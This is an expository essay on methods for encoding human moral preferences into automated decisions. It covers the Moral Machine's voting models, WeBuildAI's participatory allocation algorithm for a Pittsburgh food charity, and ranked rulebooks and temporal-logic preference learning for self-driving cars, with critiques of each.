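Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. Each test had five options, and the correct answer was the winner of a Borda count over the voters' true preferences. When the program learned the weights of 20 voters from 30 comparisons each, it found the correct winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons each. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 20 lowered these figures to 74.6% and 88.2%. To test averaging by itself, the researchers started from the true weights, and accuracy rose to 93.9% as they added voters.

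The real voters made only about 14 comparisons each on 23 features, so many of their individual models are probably poor. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this and point to later work that treats voters' weights as draws from a common distribution. That approach uses everyone's answers to help estimate each voter's model, and it improved predictions on the Moral Machine data.

With the real data, they could test only the averaging, because nobody knows which option 1.3 million people would have elected. They ran 3,000 dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so averaging loses little of what the individual models contain. But both choices come from those models, so the match would be just as close if the models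 represented the voters' preferences inaccurately. Testing the models on held-out answers would have checked their accuracy.

### When the average overrules most judgements

Averaging can still go wrong when a minority has stronger preferences than the majority. Suppose 60 voters prefer option A to option B by 1, and 40 voters prefer B to A by 2. The average favors B by 0.2, even though most voters prefer A.

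| | A's advantage over B | Judgements favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| 60 voters | 1 | 84% |
| 40 voters | −2 | 2% |
| What the 100 voters would say | | 51% |
| Averaged model | −0.2 | 42% |

The average advantage is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so the system picks B. But if each voter made one judgement, about 51% of the judgements would favour A. If each voter instead voted for the option they usually prefer, A would win 60 to 40.

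The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to rankings from one common model, and these voters have two. Averaging replaces both with a third model, in which only 42% of judgements favour A. Every common voting rule would then elect B, as the theorem guarantees, but based on ballots that these voters would not have cast. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the average weights come closest to matching the voters' average utilities. They used this as a proxy for matching the voters' rankings, which they had no straightforward way to match directly.

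The 98.2% match on two-option dilemmas suggests that such reversals are uncommon among Moral Machine voters. The simulations were unlikely to expose them because the simulated voters' weights scatter symmetrically around a common centre, so the average and the majority nearly always favour the same side of a pair.

The −2 reflects how consistently the 40 voters choose. The model gives every voter the same amount of random variation, so it can represent a more consistent voter only by making the weights larger. It gives B twice the advantage for someone who would pick it 98% of the time as for someone who would pick it 84% of the time. The system might be right to side with the 40 voters if they cared twice as much, but the comparisons never recorded how much anyone cared. Consistency may reflect conviction, or it may come from following a simple rule. A visitor who adopted the rule "let the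 car always go onward," which Awad and colleagues mention, would look very consistent.

With so few answers per person, the size of the weights is also hard to determine. Some set of 23 weights will usually predict all 14 answers correctly. Doubling those weights fits the answers even better, because the predicted probability of each answer moves closer to 100%, so no set fits best. How large the weights become depends on when the software stops searching or on some added limit, and the paper specifies neither. A voter's influence on the average could therefore depend partly on a software setting.

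### How much say a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, argue that averaging gives minorities too little influence. They model two groups, each with one set of weights shared by all its members, and calculate how often the smaller group wins when the two disagree. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. If we treat each set of weights as an arrow, a 30% minority whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's wins about 26% of disputes. At 150 degrees, where the groups disagree about most things, it wins about 13%.

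Strategic answers leave the minority worse off. The minority can exaggerate its views to pull the average towards them, but the majority can always exaggerate in the other direction and bring the average back to exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute at any stable point, where neither group gains by changing its answers. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost directly opposed, there may be no stable point.

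The researchers argue that this requires no conspiracy, since people need to know only the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. The Moral Machine gave visitors some of that information by showing them, after each session, how their priorities compared with other users'. People playing with a website had little reason to answer strategically, but they would have more if their answers were going to control real cars.

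The proofs also assume that every arrow has the same length. The original system does not require this, so a consistent minority can outvote a less consistent majority, as the 40 voters did above. This weakens the claim that the majority always dominates, but it hardly makes the system fair to minorities, because a minority that is less consistent than the majority would do even worse than Feffer and colleagues calculate.

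Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways to combine the weights. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean prevents any one person from gaining by lying, but in their two-group model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Drawing one voter at random and using that person's weights gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody benefits from lying. Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance, and it would be hard to defend after a fatal crash. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula would be enough and suggest that people with conflicting values also need ways to discuss them.

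### Answers that change

The Moral Machine treats each answer as evidence of a lasting preference. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether moral preferences are stable by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered some of the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answers to questions on which nearly everyone agreed. On controversial questions, they departed from their usual answer about 12% to 14% of the time, most often when their other choices suggested that they found the two patients nearly equal.

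The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement came from the learning method, because even models of a simulated person who always followed one rule agreed only 89% of the time.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and they changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people whose answers and rules both stayed stable. Its errors for the unstable group also tended to increase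 with time since training.

Random slips by 1.3 million people will barely move an average, so Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out when the system combines them. But inconsistency also shrinks the weights the system learns for a voter, and averaging doesn't undo that. Under the model, a person who picks one option 99% of the time has about twice as much influence on that choice as someone who picks it 86% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found that people who weighed more factors or took longer to decide gave less stable answers. If the same is true of car dilemmas, the system gives less influence to people who think harder about them.

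Some changes of mind are improvements. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, some participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of quality of life. Averaging that person's earlier and later answers would represent neither opinion. Later answers aren't always better, though, since people also simplify their decisions when they get tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred, so researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

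Changes that push everyone in the same direction don't cancel out either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists influences on human moral judgement, including how someone frames the outcome and how emotionally vivid the case is. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes studies in which context affected driving decisions, especially decisions about self-sacrifice. According to *Morality on the road*, a study of everyday traffic situations, earlier research found that the factors behind people's moral judgements work differently when the stakes are low. Every Moral Machine dilemma involved certain death, but cars will much more often have to divide small risks among road users, and the learned weights may not be a good guide to that.

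### Who answered, and what the site asked

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, so Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as a definitive account of what society prefers. They think the sample is close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to be early users of driverless cars. That offers carmakers some reassurance, but the people a car might hit include many outside this group.

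Some evidence suggests that the broad pattern would survive a better sample. Among the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey about themselves, none of the six traits examined, such as age, income or religiosity, reversed the direction of any preference. But preferences often conflict in a dilemma, and then their strengths matter too. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, the decision depends on how much more a young life counts. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere. The voting system counts every visitor equally, so its answer to such a dilemma depends on which countries had the most visitors. Even after the researchers set aside countries with fewer than 100 respondents, the number per country in the full dataset ranged from 101 to 448,125.

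Even a representative sample can give misleading results if the question is badly designed. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) point out that the Moral Machine made people choose whom to kill, without letting them say that a characteristic shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray recruited roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. Overall, the results from these forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's. When other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

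The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this with a second study, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, but opinion on lawbreakers reversed, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over those who break it.

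The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors still strongly favoured saving the young, but equal treatment was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, even though choices in the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters. Each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, which may have discouraged larger corrections.

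The two methods thus give different results on age, but both indicate that people don't want cars to weigh social status. The voting system learned only from the dilemmas, so it can't distinguish biases people would reject from principles they would defend. An operator could at least remove the features that people reject when asked directly. Noothigattu and colleagues also question whether gender and profession should affect who lives or dies.

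### From what people prefer to what is right

Even perfect data, fairly combined, would not solve Hume's problem that what people ought to choose cannot be derived from what they do choose. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, and that society's shared view is a workable approximation until they do. They also quote an argument that combining many people's moral views may produce something better than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

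That argument works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging won't remove a prejudice that most people share. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might well reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars on the road. Awad and colleagues also say that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy. They argue that policymakers should still know about these preferences, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable, though this is a stronger reason to collect the data than to base the rules on it.

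Even so, researchers still use the Moral Machine's averages as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly each of nine factors affects a language model's choices, then scores the model by its distance from the human averages. By this measure, a model that ignored social status would score worse than an otherwise identical one that favoured high-status people as much as the public did. Yet most visitors who used the sliders would presumably prefer the model that ignored status.

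Some researchers would combine public opinion with expert judgement, which *Goodness behind a wheel* describes as a hybrid methodology. Experts could reject a popular preference that rests on prejudice, though someone would have to choose the experts.

Noothigattu and colleagues also propose limiting the problem by applying the law first, so that the learned weights would rank only legal options. Designers could add legal and ethical principles over time, and these would not have to settle every case because the vote would remain as a fallback. However, the prototype includes no legal step, and the researchers call adding such principles the most important challenge ahead. The step could change the system a great deal. German ethics guidelines, for instance, rule out distinctions based on personal features, which would leave the car with little to consider beyond how many people would die,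 whether they are passengers and whether they are crossing legally.

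## 412 Food Rescue: stakeholders build models that vote for them

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops, canteens and caterers to food pantries, shelters and other non-profits. Its dispatchers decide who gets each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher may handle more than 100. In 2018, 20% of recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to pick places they had used recently. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save time and spread the food more evenly. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe how they had the people involved design it.

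Like the Moral Machine system, which some of the same researchers built, WeBuildAI fits a model to each person's pairwise comparisons and has the models vote. Unlike the Moral Machine participants, the people modelled had a stake in the outcome as donors, recipient organisations, volunteers or staff, and they could inspect and replace their models. WeBuildAI also has all the models vote on every donation instead of averaging them in advance. This takes about five seconds, which is fast enough for a dispatcher.

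The participants mainly had to weigh distance against need. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient shortens volunteers' drives but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less.

### Two ways to express a view

The features came from interviews about fair allocation that Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017) held with the charity's stakeholders. The WeBuildAI team kept the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. Five describe the donation and the recipient: travel time, type of food, the number of clients served, weeks since the last donation and total donations over three months. The other three describe the clients' neighbourhood: its income, poverty rate and access to fresh food. The team left out addresses and types of organisation because these might indicate clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers.

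The study started with 23 participants, counting a couple who answered together as one. In the first session, each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients while thinking aloud, and a program fitted their answers to a random utility model like the one in the Moral Machine system. In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, under which the recipient with the most points ranked first. For example, a rule might give 20 points to a recipient that has waited 12 weeks for food, five to one that got some last week, and up to 30 for a high poverty rate. Participants tried their rules on a few pairs and adjusted them, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

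In the third session, participants chose between the two models. They first answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed them both models as graphs, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who completed every session, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own written rule.

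| Participant | New choices the learned model predicted | New choices the written rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Charity employee | 92% | 86% |
| Director of a shelter and pantry | 90% | 76% |
| Volunteer in her 60s | 56% | 80% |
| Volunteer in her 20s | 68% | 88% |
| Average of the 14 people tested | 83% | 78% |

The learned model did better for ten of the 14 participants, but the test favoured it because the questions took the same form as its training questions and many participants had retrained it after writing their rules. Each person's figure also has a margin of error of roughly ten points, since the test had 50 questions. For the older volunteer in the table, the learned model did little better than chance, so a system without written rules would have represented her badly.

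Stakeholders did not always choose the more accurate model. The shelter director chose his written rule even though it predicted his answers less well than the learned model, because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. For the charity employee, comparing pairs had drawn attention to daily operations and travel time, while writing a rule had led her to favour poorer areas. She found the written rule appealing but chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

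Neither version is obviously her real view. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules brings out people's ideals, while comparisons bring out feelings and practical constraints. An operator who uses only one method therefore influences the answer. Having people build both models and choose between them lets them see that influence, though it doesn't remove it.

The learned models also could not represent a preference for mid-sized organisations, which several participants favoured and which can use a carload of food without being overwhelmed. A model that gives size a single weight can only favour bigger organisations or smaller ones. The team tried curved models, which in principle fit such preferences better, but they predicted slightly less well because there were so few answers per person. A written rule could give mid-sized organisations the most points.

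### Counting the votes

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count. With $m$ options, a voter's $k$-th choice gets $m-k$ points, and the option with the highest total wins. In the paper's example, voter 1 ranks three options a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them b, c, a:

| Option | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Total |
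|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final ranking is b, a, c. If only first choices counted, a and b would tie. Under Borda, b wins because voter 1 ranks it second, whereas voter 2 ranks a last.

The system counts rankings, and doubling all of a person's weights leaves that person's ranking unchanged. Consistent voters therefore don't get the extra influence they had under the Moral Machine system's averaging. The drawback is that a ranking can't record how much someone cares. *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (Kahng, 2021), a thesis by one of the WeBuildAI researchers, suggests letting people mark each preference as strong, weak or indifferent, which might also make the questions easier to answer.

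The researchers chose Borda partly because learned models make mistakes. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), another member of the team, summarises a theorem showing that errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. The theorem assumes that each predicted ranking varies randomly around the voter's true one. That may hold for slips in individual answers, but not for the mid-sized organisations, where several people's models are wrong for the same reason.

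Recent theory also limits how much Borda can lose by ignoring strength of preference. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) compares the average utility of the best option with that of the Borda winner. It assumes noisy voters who follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. The first figure can exceed the second by a factor of at most

$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

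where $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. The factor is about 2.2 when $\beta = 1$ and about 5.1 when $\beta = 5$, and earlier work had only a bound that grew with $\beta^2$. The guarantee weakens as voters become more consistent, because someone who always picks the same option reveals nothing about how much better it is. It also describes very large electorates, so it offers limited reassurance about 23 models.

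Those 23 models do not have equal votes. In a workshop and later interviews, all but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the system uses the average of the weights they proposed:

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
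| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Participants gave staff the most voting weight because staff know the whole operation, and donors the least because their part ends when the food leaves the building. Donors agreed that they should have the least. Still, one employee's model counts about five times as much as a pantry operator's.

A recipient could try to gain influence by answering strategically. Lee and colleagues consider this very unlikely to work, since each model affects many decisions that nobody can foresee. But a pantry's size and its neighbourhood's poverty rate change slowly, so a large pantry in a well-off area could benefit repeatedly by exaggerating the importance of size. With about 3% of the vote it would not gain much, though several similar pantries doing the same might. The researchers say the question needs testing in practice.

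The system shows a dispatcher the top 12 recipients from the vote, with each one's Borda score and average rank in each stakeholder group, and the dispatcher decides. Almost all participants liked having a person make the final choice, because dispatchers know things that aren't in the data. One employee gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and makes pies with them.

### Replaying five months of donations

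The researchers tested the voting system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

| | Dispatchers' actual choices | Voting system, replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
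| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the voting system closed most of the gap between the dispatchers and random choice. It also cut the typical distance slightly. The charity had worried that fairer allocation would mean more driving, but the dispatchers' habits had apparently made allocation less fair and distances longer.

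The replay probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. It excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that kind of food, but it could not account for pantries that did not answer the phone or had no room that day, which real dispatchers had to work around. It also compared the voting system only with dispatchers and chance. A simple formula favouring nearby recipients with a long wait might have done about as well, so the gains are evidence for using a consistent rule, but not specifically for having stakeholders vote on it.

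The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews. Participants said that including several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. One volunteer still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access. All the participants had chosen to take part, spent hours with the researchers and received $10 an hour. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. People who only receive food under the rule do not have that reason to trust it, and the study did not test how they would react.

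The exercise helped the charity before anyone used the algorithm. Employees discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They also learned that some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives, though they had assumed volunteers cared mostly about short drives. One employee wondered whether the charity had been hearing only from the volunteers who complained.

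### What the charity put into service

The researchers planned to deploy the system next, but the voting models do not appear to have gone into service. The charity's dispatchers now use a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero, which provides software to food rescue organisations, developed it after research with Min Kyung Lee, who led WeBuildAI. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes how the tool removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have gone a while without a donation. The description includes no personal models or voting.

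The two ranking factors are the ones that staff had weighted most heavily in 2018. The other groups' models had weighted every factor except size fairly evenly, including poverty and income. Food Rescue Hero says it left out food insecurity because the data are patchy across the areas it serves. That is a practical reason, but the WeBuildAI models had used census figures for poverty and income, which cover the whole United States. The tool in use resembles the staff's view more than the compromise that participants had negotiated.

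The only outcome figures from real use concern this simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that rarely served organisations received more donations within a few months of the tool's release. Ridge, one of its directors, later reported in *People over algorithms* that sites in the lowest quarter had doubled their number of deliveries. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because sites that had an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next one. Donations may also have grown overall, and neither account gives a comparison group.

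Other algorithms did reach daily use at the charity, but they deal with volunteers. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes one that addresses the uncertainty of relying on volunteers. In *RescueLens*, Raman, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe another, which has used a language model since May 2025 to sort volunteers' comments and suggest which donors and recipients the staff should contact.

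Alexandros Psomas, another WeBuildAI researcher, later helped automate a similar programme in Indiana without using learned models of voters. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes an algorithm that matches truck drivers carrying rejected loads with food banks. It finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person served. At worst, the driver goes to the first food bank, comes back and then drives to the destination. None of those three legs can be longer than the best route through a food bank, so the trip is at most three times as long as necessary. The researchers prove that no algorithm can guarantee both a lower multiple and meaningful fairness. In simulations for Indiana, drivers went only 12% further than necessary on average.

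The platform went live in April 2024. Anyone can check its rule by hand, and it comes with guarantees that WeBuildAI lacks. But the designers decided that fairness means equal food per food-insecure person, and a food bank that disagrees can only turn down a load. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a charity with few staff and one widely accepted goal. Asking stakeholders is more useful when they disagree about how to balance several goals, as 412 Food Rescue's did.

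### Who had a seat

No one who ate the food helped design the Pittsburgh algorithm. Lee and colleagues give two main reasons: these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them. Eight staff members from recipient organisations represented them instead, including one from an animal shelter.

The first reason justifies not asking clients how far volunteers should drive, but it doesn't justify leaving them out altogether. Clients know best whether the food arrives when they can collect it and whether they can cook it. Asking them might have led to different features, since the system classifies donations only as common, such as bread or produce, or uncommon, such as meat or prepared meals. Kahng calls the absence of clients a gap that future work should fill, and the WeBuildAI team planned to recruit them for the next version.

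The participants were also a narrow group. All but one were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers in Pittsburgh. Driving for the charity also requires a car and free time. All three employees completed every session, but only two of the six donors did. The eight people who left early still vote through models trained on their first answers, although they never got to compare two versions of their model and choose one.

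Even a well-chosen group's views will change. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) quotes a practitioner on another resource-allocation project, whose stakeholders' priorities changed greatly along the way. Someone might start out wanting resources close to home, then compare cases and wonder whether poverty should count too. The group's membership also kept changing, which changed the definition of the best allocation. WeBuildAI treats such changes as progress, since its sessions are meant to help people work out what they think. It let participants retrain their models at home, but a model that nobody updates will keep voting according to its owner's old views.

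### Options nobody offered

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, object to the format itself. Their example is San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and, from 2011, an algorithm matched children to places. The district had hoped for more equal access and more diverse classrooms, but the system made segregation worse. In 2018 the school board voted to replace it.

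They argue that many families could not express what they needed by ranking schools. Parents had 72 elementary schools to research, which favoured those with time and well-informed friends. Some families had no car and no school bus to the schools they might have preferred. An African American parents' council wanted good programmes in its own neighbourhoods, but parents could only rank schools that already existed. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated, so a better way of combining the rankings could not have fixed the segregation.

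The same objection applies to food. People choosing between two pantries cannot ask for the load to be split, for a refrigerator at the smaller one, or for less bread. Robertson and Salehi acknowledge that WeBuildAI partly meets the objection, because participants could influence the system's parameters as well as judge its outputs. They could write a rule that ignored size or included an exception. The features came from open interviews, but once the list was fixed, a written rule could only assign points to features on it.

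Deliberation can go further because it lets people question the list. Robertson and Salehi suggest having families discuss which school features should count before weighting them, with simulations to inform the discussion. In 2014, a doctoral student showed San Francisco officials that a proposal to give local pupils higher priority would set back equal access, and the officials rejected it. WeBuildAI's only deliberation was a one-hour workshop where five people discussed whether all groups should have equal votes, a question that comparing pairs of pantries could not have raised. Its researchers think more public discussion might be necessary where opinion is polarised.

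*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) treats a decision with conflicting stakeholders as a problem of learning and optimisation. Its framework starts from an existing prediction model and tries several strategies for turning predictions into decisions, including compromise functions that trade one group's interests against another's. It then scores each strategy on measures such as accuracy and fairness, weighted by the user's preferences, and selects the best. In Pittsburgh, this would mean choosing among whole allocation policies instead of pantries, so people could see cumulative effects that a single comparison hides. But someone still has to draw up the strategies and measures, and a family or pantry that wants something else is no better off.

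Procaccia presents generative social choice as a way to produce the missing options. A language model reads what participants have written, predicts how satisfied each would be with a given statement, and drafts new statements meant to satisfy a large enough group. For a food charity, such a system could propose splitting loads or delivering in the evening if clients had asked for those changes, though the charity would still need to find drivers.

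## Rulebooks: ranked rules for self-driving cars, tuned to human judgement

The stakeholders in Pittsburgh could trade distance against need. A self-driving car also has several goals, but few people would let it trade a pedestrian's life for any number of smooth journeys. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to write down these goals without adding them up. They developed it for the cars of their employer, nuTonomy.

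A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority among them. Each rule gives a violation score to a whole outcome, meaning the paths of the car and everyone around it. The score is zero if the outcome complies and grows as the violation gets worse. A rule for a 45 km/h limit could score 1 for any speeding, but then slowing down would not lower the score once the car had sped. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. Under the second measure, ten seconds of speeding with a peak of 50 km/h would score 50, and twenty seconds with a peak of 46 km/h would score 20. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid a collision. A rulebook forbids no outcome outright, so the car can still choose between options when all of them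 break a rule.

The order can be partial. One rule may outrank another, two rules may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave their order open. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher one:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y) \text{ there is } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

When the rules are ranked in a single order, the top rule decides and each lower rule only breaks ties, as in alphabetical order. Censi and colleagues prove that the resulting preferences are always transitive, whereas GenEth's are not always so.

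### Four ways past an obstacle

One of their examples has a car approaching an obstacle in its lane. It can take one of four paths, which the researchers score on four rules:

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: carry on until the obstacle blocks the way | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
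| d: cross the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose blockage has the highest priority and length the lowest, and the rulebook leaves the order of the other two open. Path a is then the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. Path b is not comparable with c or d, so the car's designers are free to choose either b or c. Deciding between lane keeping and clearance settles the matter:

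| Priorities, highest first | Paths, best first |
|---|---|
| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, length | b, c, d, a |
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, length | c, d, b, a |

When Censi and colleagues gave both rankings to their test car's planning software, the car stayed in the lane under the first and crossed the boundary under the second.

For that test, they replaced the yes-or-no clearance score with $\max(0, C_0 - l)$, where $l$ is the gap between the car's path and the obstacle and $C_0$ is the smallest acceptable gap. If $C_0$ is one metre and path b leaves 0.8 metres, path b violates the rule by 0.2 metres, so a car that ranks clearance first takes path c. If an algorithm learned from local drivers that 0.7 metres is enough, path b would comply and the car would take it under either ranking. Learning one threshold can therefore change the car's path as much as swapping two priorities.

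### What data can change

Censi and colleagues call thresholds such as $C_0$ "great candidates" for learning because they let a car adapt to the local driving culture. An algorithm can also learn some of the priorities, or a violation measure, for instance from recorded driving. The researchers would write the top rules by hand and learn only some of the lower ones.

There are many rules to write. nuTonomy's production software had about 15, and the researchers estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Developers therefore need to extend a rulebook without undoing what earlier developers decided. Three operations provably keep every strict preference between outcomes that the rulebook already implies:

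- Priority refinement ranks two rules whose order was open.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

In the obstacle example, ranking clearance above lane keeping settled the open choice between paths b and c in favor of c, and path a stayed last. A government could use this property to publish a short base rulebook and let each region or manufacturer fill in the details.

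But the guarantee doesn't cover the changes a learning algorithm is most likely to make. Swapping two rules that are already ranked reverses some preferences, as it did for b and c, and changing $C_0$ can do the same. After either change, developers need to recheck every earlier decision that depended on those rules.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

A traffic rule usually says when something must hold, so engineers often write it in temporal logic. Signal temporal logic, a version for measurements that change over time, has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A speed limit becomes

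$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\big(v(t) < v_{\text{limit}}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" between 0 and $T$. Each formula also has a robustness value, which measures how comfortably a drive satisfies it. For an "always" formula, this is the smallest margin at any moment. A car that travels at 43, 47 and 44 km/h under a limit of 45 has margins of 2, −2 and 1, so its robustness is −2. The minus sign marks a violation and the number gives its size.

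Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use this sign to protect safety while learning a passenger's preferences. They multiply the margins within a formula by positive weights and fit the weights to the passenger's pairwise comparisons. A positive weight can't turn a negative margin into a positive one, so a drive that breaks the formula never outranks one that obeys it, whatever the passenger chose.

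Eight participants each compared 50 pairs of lawful drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. On held-out pairs, the method predicted 77% of choices at the stop sign and 91% at the crossing, about as well as two ordinary preference learners. The researchers then tested one participant's models on pairs of one lawful and one unlawful drive. The ordinary learners, which had trained only on lawful drives, ranked the lawful drive higher in 40% and 31% of pairs. After training on 50 mixed pairs as well, they reached 87% and 100%, but without a guarantee for other pairs. A follow-up by Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, finds the weights that satisfy the most comparisons, while the original method only searched for good ones. It also warns that assuming users prefer safe options can be fatal if they can't judge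 safety reliably.

The guarantee doesn't cover two drives that both break the formula, and the learned weights can rank such drives against the passenger's priorities. Suppose the formula requires enough distance from pedestrians and a low enough speed, and a drive's score is the smaller of the two weighted margins. A passenger who cares most about distance might end up with a weight of 0.25 on distance and 1 on speed, because the small weight makes the distance margin the smaller one, and so the one that sets the score, in most drives that satisfy the formula. A drive that misses the distance requirement by 2 then scores −0.5, while one that breaks the speed requirement by 1 scores −1, so the drive that comes too close to a pedestrian ranks higher. A rulebook that puts distance above speed would rank them the other way round.

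### Does putting safety first make learning safe?

Censi and colleagues claim that, with the safety rules on top, a rulebook lets a car adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". The ranking does support this, because if one outcome violates the top rule more than another, nothing an algorithm learns about lower rules can rank it above the other. But whether this keeps anyone safe depends on what the car can predict, what the top rules contain and who chose them.

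A rulebook scores outcomes, but a self-driving car has to select a path using predicted outcomes. Suppose someone fed the learning algorithm false data until it reduced the minimum gap beside parked cars to five centimetres. If the car predicted no collision, the no-collision rule would allow a path that close, but the car could still hit a door that someone opened unexpectedly. The clearance rule ranks low, but it protects people when the car's predictions are wrong. An algorithm that weakens it makes the car more dangerous, even if the top-ranked no-collision rule stays the same.

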